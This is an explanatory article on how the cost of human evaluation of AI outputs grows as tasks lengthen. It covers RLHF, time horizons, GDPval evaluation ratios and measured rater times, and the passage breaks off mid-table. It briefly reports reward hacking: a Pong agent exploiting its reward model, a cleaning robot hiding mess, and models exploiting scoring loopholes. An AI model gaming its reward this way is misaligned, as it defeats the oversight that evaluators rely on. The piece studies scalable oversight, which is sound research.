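# The rising cost of human judgment as AI tasks grow longer and need experts

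## Human judgments in AI training and the argument that they are running short

In AI development, human judgment means a person's evaluation of a model's output. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to read answers, pick the better of two, or mark an answer right or wrong. Some raters are crowd workers who do short tasks online, and others are professionals such as doctors or programmers. Developers use their judgments to train models toward outputs that people prefer and to help measure whether a new model is better than the last.

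Most chatbot answers are short, but models now also write long reports, change large codebases and work alone on tasks that would take a person many hours. This work takes longer to judge, and often only a specialist can judge it. Since at least 2016, AI researchers have warned that training needs more human judgment than developers can afford.

### From a rater's choice to a training signal

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the language model against the reward model.

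Developers usually collect feedback by asking for preference comparisons. The language model writes two answers to the same request, such as two explanations of why the sky is blue, and a rater reads both and chooses the better one. Developers could ask for a score out of ten instead, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made the comparison method popular, found that people give comparisons more consistently than scores.

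A single choice carries little information about any other pair of answers. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes an output and returns a number, r. Christiano and colleagues connected these numbers to choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

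Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If output A scores 1 point higher than output B, the chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

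Reinforcement learning, the last step, is learning by trial and error. The language model writes many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Because no person needs to look at these outputs, a few thousand human judgments can guide training on a far larger number of outputs. This saving made the method affordable.

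The saving has a limit, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' preferences and training pushes the language model toward whatever the copy gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley over and over. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the model learns, which means a developer cannot buy one batch of judgments and train on it indefinitely.

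Two other training signals don't need a human rater. An outcome-only reward comes from an automatic check of the final result, such as a unit test that runs code and compares its output with the correct one, and doesn't depend on how the model reached that result. AI feedback replaces human judgments with a model's. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only people could give reliable feedback in the early years of RLHF, but that this changed quickly as models improved. Lambert adds that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

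### Agent runs and the time horizon

An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until it stops. The full record of these actions and results is an agent run. Researchers commonly describe how demanding such tasks have become using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

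Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

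*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the later model o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) compared two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve, though the uncertainty range for the second ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

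The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model takes or how long a person would need to judge the result. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria so that software could do the scoring, but people still make some judgments. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs, and several reviewers examine any run in which the model may have exploited a loophole in the scoring. Setting up the tasks also takes human labor, and longer tasks take more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people do each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

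The reliability of these figures is disputed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a sharper criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, much of the work that models do reliably, and that people might have to judge, is much shorter than the headline horizons suggest. Judging time would then still grow, but more slowly.

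### The premises

The case that human judgment is running short has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The outputs that people have to judge are getting longer. Time horizons are the main evidence, and the newest figures are in "Measured time to judge agent runs".
2. The time a person needs to judge an output grows with the length of the task. The arithmetic is in "What one judgment costs and how the cost grows with task length". The measurements are in "Measured time to judge long documents and code changes" and "Measured time to judge agent runs".
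3. Fewer people are competent to judge the harder outputs, and those people cost more per hour. The evidence on pay is in "What raters are paid".
4. The number of judgments that training needs does not fall enough to compensate. This is the subject of "How many judgments training needs".
5. Human judgment therefore becomes the binding constraint on AI development, meaning the input whose shortage limits progress, and developers turn to substitutes. Four sections deal with the substitutes and aids, from "Rewards from automatic checks of the outcome" to "AI help for human judges". "Document review in lawsuits as a precedent" covers an older case of the same pressure, and the conclusion itself comes under examination in "Whether human judgment limits AI development, and whether its cost drove the change in methods".

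The total cost of human judgments is the product of the quantities in the second, third and fourth premises, so no single premise shows much alone. If a judgment takes ten times as long and the rater earns three times as much per hour, each judgment costs thirty times as much. But the total stays the same if training needs only a thirtieth as many judgments. A shortage follows only if the number of judgments needed falls by a smaller factor than the cost of each one rises.

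Rising costs alone don't establish the conclusion. A company might pay thirty times as much for human judgments and still spend far more on computing, in which case extra raters would do little to speed it up. The two halves of the conclusion are also in tension, because the better substitutes such as automatic checks and AI feedback work, the less a shortage of raters can slow a company down.

A move to substitutes for human judgment also does not prove that cost was the reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check whether an answer is correct. Developers may have focused on these fields to avoid paying raters, but they may equally have done so because automatic checks gave them a very effective training signal.

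### Early statements of the problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named the problem "scalable oversight". Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can satisfy by covering the mess. Amodei and colleagues proposed treating oversight as a limited resource. The robot would receive the careful evaluation on a small fraction of its attempts and learn which quick signals predict it. They accepted that each careful judgment takes a long time and hoped to need very few.

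A year later Christiano and colleagues showed that the hope was realistic, at least for simple tasks. They had contractors compare pairs of video clips of simulated robots and of agents playing Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and a comparison took three to five seconds on average. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also made 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They estimated that their method reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from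 reducing human time further.

Those prices depended on short clips and untrained raters. Christiano and colleagues found that, after the initial time a rater needed to understand the scene, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, so they kept the clips short. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time. A rater can often tell from a two-second clip whether a robot is walking well, but would learn almost nothing from two seconds' worth of a legal brief or a codebase, so the low cost of 2017 does not carry over easily to longer work.

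In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) addressed harder cases, on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. For example, writing an excellent research paper takes great skill and labor, but reviewing one is often much easier. Evaluation can still be a lot of work, however. To train a model to write fantasy novels, the user would have to read an entire novel for each judgment. Leike and colleagues left open whether a realistic budget would buy enough feedback to make a reward model sufficiently accurate. They suggested that other models could help the rater by summarizing the plot or checking the grammar, and that these helpers could learn from human feedback on their own, simpler tasks. They considered it an important open question whether the helpers' mistakes would build up from one stage to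 the next.

By 2023 every major developer was using RLHF, and Casper and colleagues reviewed its problems. They classed the tradeoff between the cost and quality of human feedback as fundamental, meaning that refining the method would not remove it. In their example, including long conversations in the training data makes the feedback less efficient or lowers its quality, but leaving them out means the model learns less about how to behave in them. Paying raters per item makes this worse because it rewards hurrying. Even on the short outputs of the time, raters in three well-known studies agreed with one another or with the researchers in only 63% to 77% of cases.

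The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem of scalable oversight to two separate causes, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. For outputs like these, paying raters to spend more time may not produce a correct judgment.

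Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if people with AI assistance could reliably judge any single action of a very powerful model, judging all its actions during training would cost too much. It proposes giving most of the judging to cheaper AI systems, which will be less accurate than AI-assisted people and typically weaker than the models they oversee.

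## What one judgment costs and how the cost grows with task length

The cost of a human judgment depends on how long the rater takes, how much the rater earns and how many raters judge the same item:

$$\text{cost per judgment} = \text{minutes} \times \text{pay per minute} \times \text{raters per item} + \text{overhead}$$

Suppose a rater who earns $20 an hour takes two minutes to compare two chatbot answers. The comparison costs $0.67 in wages, or $2 if three raters do it. Developers use several raters because raters often disagree. Developers also pay overhead, which covers everything besides wages, such as platform fees, recruiting and testing raters, and checking their work.

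*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that do research on the web, estimates that a person would need about 3 hours for each of 110 tasks. At $15 an hour, with one person per task and no platform fees, that comes to $4,950. A second person per task would double it. This is the price of doing the tasks, not of judging them, but the cost of judging is calculated the same way.

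*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verifying a task as the wage multiplied by the time it takes to get feedback, divided by a measure of human skill. In such a model, a specialist who earns twice as much as a generalist but works twice as fast costs no more per judgment. Higher pay for experts therefore raises the cost only when they are not proportionally faster, or when a generalist could not judge the work at all.

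### The evaluation ratio

The number of minutes is the hardest term to predict because it depends on the work. The evaluation ratio relates those minutes to the size of the task. It is the time a qualified person needs to judge a piece of work divided by the time a qualified person needs to produce it. If one lawyer takes ten hours to draft a contract and another takes two hours to judge it, the ratio is 0.2. Both times are for humans, so the model's speed doesn't affect the ratio.

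As tasks get longer, the ratio could stay the same, fall or rise.

The cost of judgment per hour of task stays the same if judging time grows in proportion to the task's length, as when a rater reads everything once at a steady pace. This is easiest to imagine for work made of separate pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems take about a thousand times as long to judge as one, and many raters can share the work. But METR counts such a bundle as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Judging such a task is harder to divide among raters and may not take a fixed share of the task's time.

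The ratio falls if checking is much easier than doing, as Leike and colleagues assumed for many tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 software tasks, estimates that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Some of the tasks are to reproduce an existing software library, and automated tests can check the result by comparing its behavior with the original's. Once the tests exist, the human time per check is close to zero, however long the task. Tests can't easily check appearance and ease of use, so for some tasks that involve copying a whole product, the benchmark adds an AI agent that operates the finished product and checks both.

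The ratio rises if mistakes are harder to find in long work. They can be harder to find partly because the parts of a long piece of work depend on each other. A report with 10 sections has 45 pairs of sections that might contradict each other, and one with 20 has 190. Raters may also have to look beyond the finished product. *DeepFinance* (2026) tests agents on financial analysis, including tasks that can take an analyst 20 to 30 hours or more. Its graders examine the agent's sources, calculations and revisions as well as the final document, to check whether the evidence supported the agent's decisions.

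The time a rater needs to judge an agent's run can depend on knowing where to look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. A rater with a list of outside changes could find the mistake in about a minute, but might otherwise have to read all 98 actions. The length of the record is also a poor guide to the size of the task, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty.

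*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with AI in scientific research, argues that an output's length does not show how long it will take to check. The time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what would happen if the claim were wrong. Confirming a one-page derivation may require a new experiment, and the experiment takes just as long if the derivation is correct. Checking time therefore probably varies as much by field as by length.

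There is little data on the ratio of judging time to the time a person takes to do the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, found that only a small set of benchmarks report how long a person takes to do each task. Without that number, no one can calculate the ratio, even if the judging time is known.

### GDPval

The best measurement of both times comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025), which compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each sector, the highest-earning occupations that people do mainly on a computer.

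Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a deliverable, the finished product the professional made. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average. The measurements of time and cost come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

Expert judges from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in detail. They could sometimes guess from the style which model had written a deliverable, so the comparison was not perfectly blind. Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with partial credit when only one of them called a tie.

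The average task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361. Judging took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86, when they saw a task for the first time. The evaluation ratio, which is judging time divided by task time, was therefore about 0.27.

Several things make this ratio less certain than it looks:

- **Task times.** The 109 minutes came from monitoring software, but the 404 minutes came from the experts' own reports, which other experts validated. Such reports can be too high. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, had experts do 96 of its tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 hours. If GDPval's task times are too high by the same proportion, the true ratio is about 0.33.
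- **A second average.** Patwardhan and colleagues also give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 5 hours. Using that mean lowers the ratio to 0.19.
- **What the judging included.** The experts were comparing deliverables and writing explanations, which probably takes longer than checking a single deliverable. On the other hand, having a professional's version beside the model's may make mistakes easier to see.
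- **Familiarity.** The 109 minutes include the time an expert needed to understand the task. Later judgments of the same task should go faster.

A reasonable range for the ratio is therefore 0.2 to 0.33. GDPval gives one average judging time for all its tasks, so its data cannot show whether the ratio changes as tasks get longer.

The dollar figures are probably too low. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the times by the median US wage in each occupation, which works out to $47 an hour for judging. They acknowledge that people this experienced would cost more.

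Using several raters multiplies the cost. For each task, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables from each model and had three experts judge each one, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so testing one model took at least 1,980 hours of expert time, or more than $90,000 at $47 an hour. They tested seven models. To reduce the expense for others, they released an automated grader, which they don't consider a full substitute for experts.

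### When judging takes longer than the model saves

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate whether a professional saves time by trying a model first. In the simplest version, the professional gives the task to the model, judges the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

$$E = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where

- E is the expected total time,
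- M is the time the model takes to produce the deliverable,
- R is the time the person takes to judge it,
- H is the time the person takes to do the task, and
- w is the model's win rate, meaning how often experts preferred its deliverable to the human one. It stands in for the chance that the professional accepts the result.

The professional always spends M and R, but spends H only when the model fails, which happens with probability 1 − w. Trying the model saves time when E is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides of that inequality and rearranging gives

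$$w > \frac{M + R}{H}$$

The win rate a model needs is almost exactly the evaluation ratio, because the model's own time adds so little. GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as a person, so the win rate it needs is (4.5 + 109) / 404, or 28%. For the faster models it is closer to 27%.

The published results fit this calculation. In the table, a number above 1 means that the professional finishes faster than by working alone.

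| Model | Win rate | Speedup with no judging or repairs | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is well below the threshold. A professional who tries it first needs 464 minutes on average, an hour more than without it. With o4-mini, just above the threshold, the professional roughly breaks even. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, or 11%. If judging took no time, GPT-5 would save about 153 minutes at the same win rate, so judging takes away most of the possible time savings.

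In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, and the threshold for this to be below H is the same. Repeated attempts increase the time saved with a good model and the time lost with a bad one, because every attempt needs another judgment. GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average, and judging them would take more than 14 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this is too pessimistic, since people would improve their instructions and judge faster after the first attempt.

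The assumption that a failed deliverable is worthless is also too pessimistic. METR (2025) examined 15 code changes written by an AI agent and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one usable, a little over half the 1.3 hours the original programmers had taken. If the same were true of GDPval's tasks, judging and then fixing every deliverable would take about 81% of the time of doing the task by hand, and even a model that never won a comparison would save time. Fifteen code changes are weak evidence about 44 occupations, but they show how much the 27% threshold depends on assuming that a person redoes failed work from scratch.

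The equation also errs in the other direction, because it assigns no cost to mistakes that the person fails to notice. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

The win rate also depends on the standard the work is held to. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in GDPval, matched or beat the professional's deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. A year later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded much newer models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organization. The best two met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the output on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the employee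 standard. An output can be better than the one it is compared with and still need a person to check and correct it. Hong and colleagues did drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

When the model succeeds, the professional in the equation gets a usable deliverable, which can make up for the time spent judging. A developer who buys judgments for training wants only the verdict and pays for R every time.

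### From a two-minute comparison to a 27-hour task

GDPval's average task takes less than seven hours, and models can now do much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and found horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At GDPval's ratio, a 27-hour task takes about 7.3 hours to judge. If the rater earns $90 an hour, one judgment costs about $656, and three raters cost about $1,970. The two-minute chat comparison cost $0.67. Judging the long task once costs about 980 times as much because it takes 219 times as long and the rater earns 4.5 times as much.

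The 27-hour estimate assumes that the ratio still holds at that length. The task is four times as long as GDPval's average and a different kind of work, since METR's tasks are mostly software while GDPval covers many professions. The table shows how much the result changes if the ratio varies with task length. The falling case assumes that judging time doubles when task length quadruples, and the rising case assumes that it grows eightfold. Both rates are illustrative rather than measured.

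| Evaluation ratio | Ratio at 27 hours | Hours to judge | Cost with one rater | Cost with three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.13 | 3.6 | $330 | $980 |
| Stays the same | 0.27 | 7.3 | $656 | $1,970 |
| Rises | 0.54 | 14.6 | $1,310 | $3,940 |

Even in the falling case, one judgment costs nearly 500 times as much as the chat comparison. For the cost to stay level, the ratio would have to fall as fast as the tasks grow, so that a 27-hour task took no longer to judge than a 7-hour one. Automatic tests can keep judging time level like this, but a person who has to read the work probably can't. The ratio is also unlikely to rise forever, because a rater who finds no quicker way to check an answer can often redo the task and compare the results, which puts the ratio at about 1.

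Judging all 1,300 model runs in *SWE-Marathon* would take people about 14,000 hours, or nearly seven years for one person working full time. This estimate assumes that every task is as short as the shortest, 40 hours, and that the ratio of judging time to task time is the same as in GDPval.

Comparing two codebases costs more than comparing two paragraphs, but either comparison gives the developer at most one bit of information because it has only two possible results. It provides the full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives output A an 88% chance of winning, the rater's answer adds about half a bit on average.

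Mistakes reduce this further. Suppose two raters agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, their mistakes are independent, and there are no ties. Each rater then picks the better output about 82% of the time, and one verdict carries about a third of a bit. A majority vote of three such raters picks the better output about 92% of the time but costs three times as much.

GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable for about $0.76, compared with $361 for a professional's work. An expert's judgment cost $86, more than a hundred times as much as the output being judged. A developer can generate many more outputs for very little money, but pays the cost of judgment again for each one a person compares. Developers can get more from an expert's hours by asking for more than a preference, such as the written explanations GDPval collects or the separate verdicts on each criterion that *DeepFinance* collects.

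## Measured time to judge long documents and code changes

GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes, but the tasks varied widely in length. Other studies have timed people judging particular kinds of output, from an 80-word medical answer to an attempt to replicate a research paper. Most collected human verdicts to test an automatic grader and recorded the time only incidentally, so many of the figures are averages or estimates.

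### Medical and legal answers

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, paid six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions. Doctors had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. The answers averaged about 80 to 130 words (106 to 170 tokens), depending on the writer. The physicians rated whether each answer was correct, was relevant and explained the risks, while software recorded how long they took.

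Physicians took 239 seconds on average, or about four minutes, to rate the answer as a whole. Most people can read 130 words in well under a minute, so reading was a small part of the work.

Rating six sentences of the answer one by one took 460 seconds. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence can look irrelevant by itself and still belong in the answer. Ratings of only three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of all six and took half the time, about as long as rating the whole answer once.

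Some medical judgments are faster. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), clinical doctoral students took around two minutes to analyze a medical question and two responses. Even that much time made it hard to add more questions.

In *One note in three* (2026), a clinician judged 16 findings about possible errors in medical notes written by AI software. The median time was two minutes, with a range from 24 seconds to almost 14 minutes. When the note and a supplied quotation were enough to judge a finding, the clinician needed less than 90 seconds. The slowest finding concerned a diagnosis missing from the note, and the clinician had to read the whole transcript of the visit to judge it.

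In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians read the transcript of a visit and the patient's history, then compared three to five AI-written notes. They picked the best and worst notes and wrote grading criteria, and reported a median of 18 minutes per case. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which seems to describe the same project, reports 919 hours for 3,108 accepted sets of criteria, an average of 17.7 minutes each. These times include writing the criteria, so comparing the notes must have taken less. Half of the clinicians said they got faster with practice, and the other half noticed no change.

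Measured times for legal answers are harder to find. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. One lawyer compares every sentence of the answer with the matching part of the contract. Another also searches the rest of the contract for anything the answer left out, so a short answer about a long contract can still take a long time to check.

### Research reports

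Several companies sell "deep research" systems, which search the web or the scientific literature and write a long report with citations. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts to read three such reports on the same question and rank them. This took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 16 minutes per report. In a more demanding version, which took 90 minutes for three reports, the experts also marked irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered the question, and checked whether the cited sources supported five to eight of its central claims.

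Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time, or 83% when ties are treated more loosely. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to citations, a difference that extra time would not remove.

Larger studies found somewhat higher agreement. It was 68% in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which used more than 70 raters with master's degrees. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports and agreed 71% of the time, more often on law than on the arts. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid its raters about $28 to assess the logic of a pair of reports. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, that would pay for about 54 minutes of work.

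In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), two subject experts rated each of 45 reports, and a report took an average of 1.5 hours. That is more than five times as long as in the simple ranking by Hwang and colleagues. The two studies used different reports and asked the experts different questions, and the gap shows that the time depends heavily on what the rater has to decide.

### Replications of research papers

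The longest judging times come from OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI agents write code to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. An author of each paper helped write its rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, or 416 per paper on average. Starace and colleagues divided the criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

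In early trials, an expert needed "tens of hours" to grade one attempt. A cost comparison in the same paper assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. Both times are rough, but even 12 hours leaves only 1.7 minutes per criterion.

The rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 criteria. Grading with the largest probably doesn't take 28 times as long as grading with the smallest, because 1,815 of its criteria are about whether some part of the code ran, and a grader can likely check many of those together.

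Starace and colleagues also had people with doctoral training in machine learning try to replicate some of the papers. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours of work. If grading takes 12 hours, the evaluation ratio is 0.25, close to GDPval's 0.27. If it takes 20 hours, the ratio is 0.42. A complete replication would take a person longer than 48 hours, which would lower both ratios.

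### How judging time grows with length

| Output | Length | Judges | Minutes per judgment | Rater agreement | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question with two answers | – | Clinical doctoral students | About 2 | – | *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, 2025 |
| Finding about an AI-written medical note | From a quotation to a whole transcript | Clinician | 2 (median) | – | *One note in three*, 2026 |
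| Medical answer, rated whole | 80–130 words | Physicians | 4 | 0.74 on correctness | Bologna and colleagues, 2025 |
| Medical answer, six sentences rated singly | 80–130 words | Physicians | 7.7 | About 0.9 on correctness | Bologna and colleagues, 2025 |
| AI-written medical notes, including writing criteria | 3–5 notes | Clinicians | 18 (median) | – | *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, 2026 |
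| Research reports, ranked | 3 reports | Experts | 45–50 | 55% | Hwang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Research reports, ranked and partly checked | 3 reports | Experts | 90 | – | Hwang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Research report, rated | 1 report | Subject experts | 90 | 79% | Han and colleagues, 2025 |
| Attempt to replicate a paper | 416 criteria on average | Machine learning experts | 720 (assumed) to "tens of hours" | – | Starace and colleagues, 2025 |

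Longer outputs take longer to judge, but when raters give only an overall verdict, the time grows more slowly than the length. The physicians spent about four minutes on 100 words. At that pace, a 2,000-word report would take 80 minutes, and many research reports are longer. The experts who ranked reports spent about 16 minutes on each, enough to read 2,000 words once and think about them but not to look up many sources.

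There is less sign of such a saving when raters have to answer detailed questions. PaperBench offers a rough test of how the evaluation ratio changes with task length. If GDPval's figures are extended to a 48-hour task at the previous section's illustrative rates, judging would take about 5 hours if the ratio falls, 13 hours if it stays the same and 35 hours if it rises. The estimates for PaperBench run from 12 hours to tens of hours, which fits a constant or rising ratio better than a falling one. However, PaperBench is only one benchmark, and its grading uses hundreds of criteria, so it is much more thorough than GDPval's comparisons.

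Dividing a long text into parts takes more time but often makes the verdicts more consistent. *LongEval* (2023) found that 37 of 44 papers on long summaries had people rate the whole summary at once, and that raters agreed more when they judged whether each small unit was faithful to the source. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had raters with doctoral-level training check 12 research reports against 3,695 criteria in total, about 308 per report. Agreement was 0.84 after correcting for chance, far higher than in the studies that asked for an overall preference. But the raters only had to decide whether the report contained something, not whether it was true. At one minute per decision, a rater would need more than five hours for each report.

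### Time spent and time needed

The table shows how long raters spent, which may be less than a sound verdict needs. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this by hiding claims with known answers among those that experts were checking. The experts were doctoral students reviewing research reports on questions from their own specialties. They checked a sample of about 40 important or risky claims per report and knew their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

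The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so they must have misjudged at least 24% of the errors. Their accuracy reached 90.9% by the fourth round, after they had reviewed their verdicts against those of several AI checkers.

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that checking one difficult claim could take hours, because the evidence was scattered across technical papers, and that a report could contain hundreds of claims. Raters concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse. Even a small mismatch in expertise made them slower and less accurate, as when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on systems that retrieve documents. Adding a second rater helped less than expected. A second rater who knew the topic less well often deferred to the first, so high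 agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right.

A rough calculation suggests that experts spend far less time on a report than they would need to check every claim. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the more demanding version of the ranking task took about 14 extra minutes per report, or around two minutes for each claim checked. Han and colleagues counted 728 claims in two reports. At two minutes per claim, checking every claim in one such report would take about 12 hours, but their experts spent 1.5 hours on a report, or about 15 seconds per claim. The 12-hour estimate is too high in that some claims need no source and the extra minutes also covered other ratings. But it covers only comparing claims with the evidence the report supplies, and Huang and colleagues found that checking against the wider literature takes much longer.

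Raters who judge long reports are therefore probably sampling or skimming. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that this affects existing datasets, because people who label a whole text as faithful to its source overlook errors in single sentences. Its evidence is indirect, since it mostly uses AI judges instead of people to label the sentences. If the argument is right, a low evaluation ratio for long documents is partly due to raters skipping checks, and cost estimates based on it are too low for anyone who needs a reliable verdict.

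### Code changes

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request. A reviewer reads the changed lines, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves the change once it seems right. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how long the review takes. A reviewer can quickly approve a new name for a variable that appears in 300 places, but may have to trace every part of the program that uses a payment function to check a one-line change to it. The time also depends on how well the reviewer knows the code and how much of it the automatic tests cover.

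Recent studies of AI-written code mostly use timestamps, which include the time a change waits for review. They can't provide an evaluation ratio, but they show what happens when code grows faster than the number of reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

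| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
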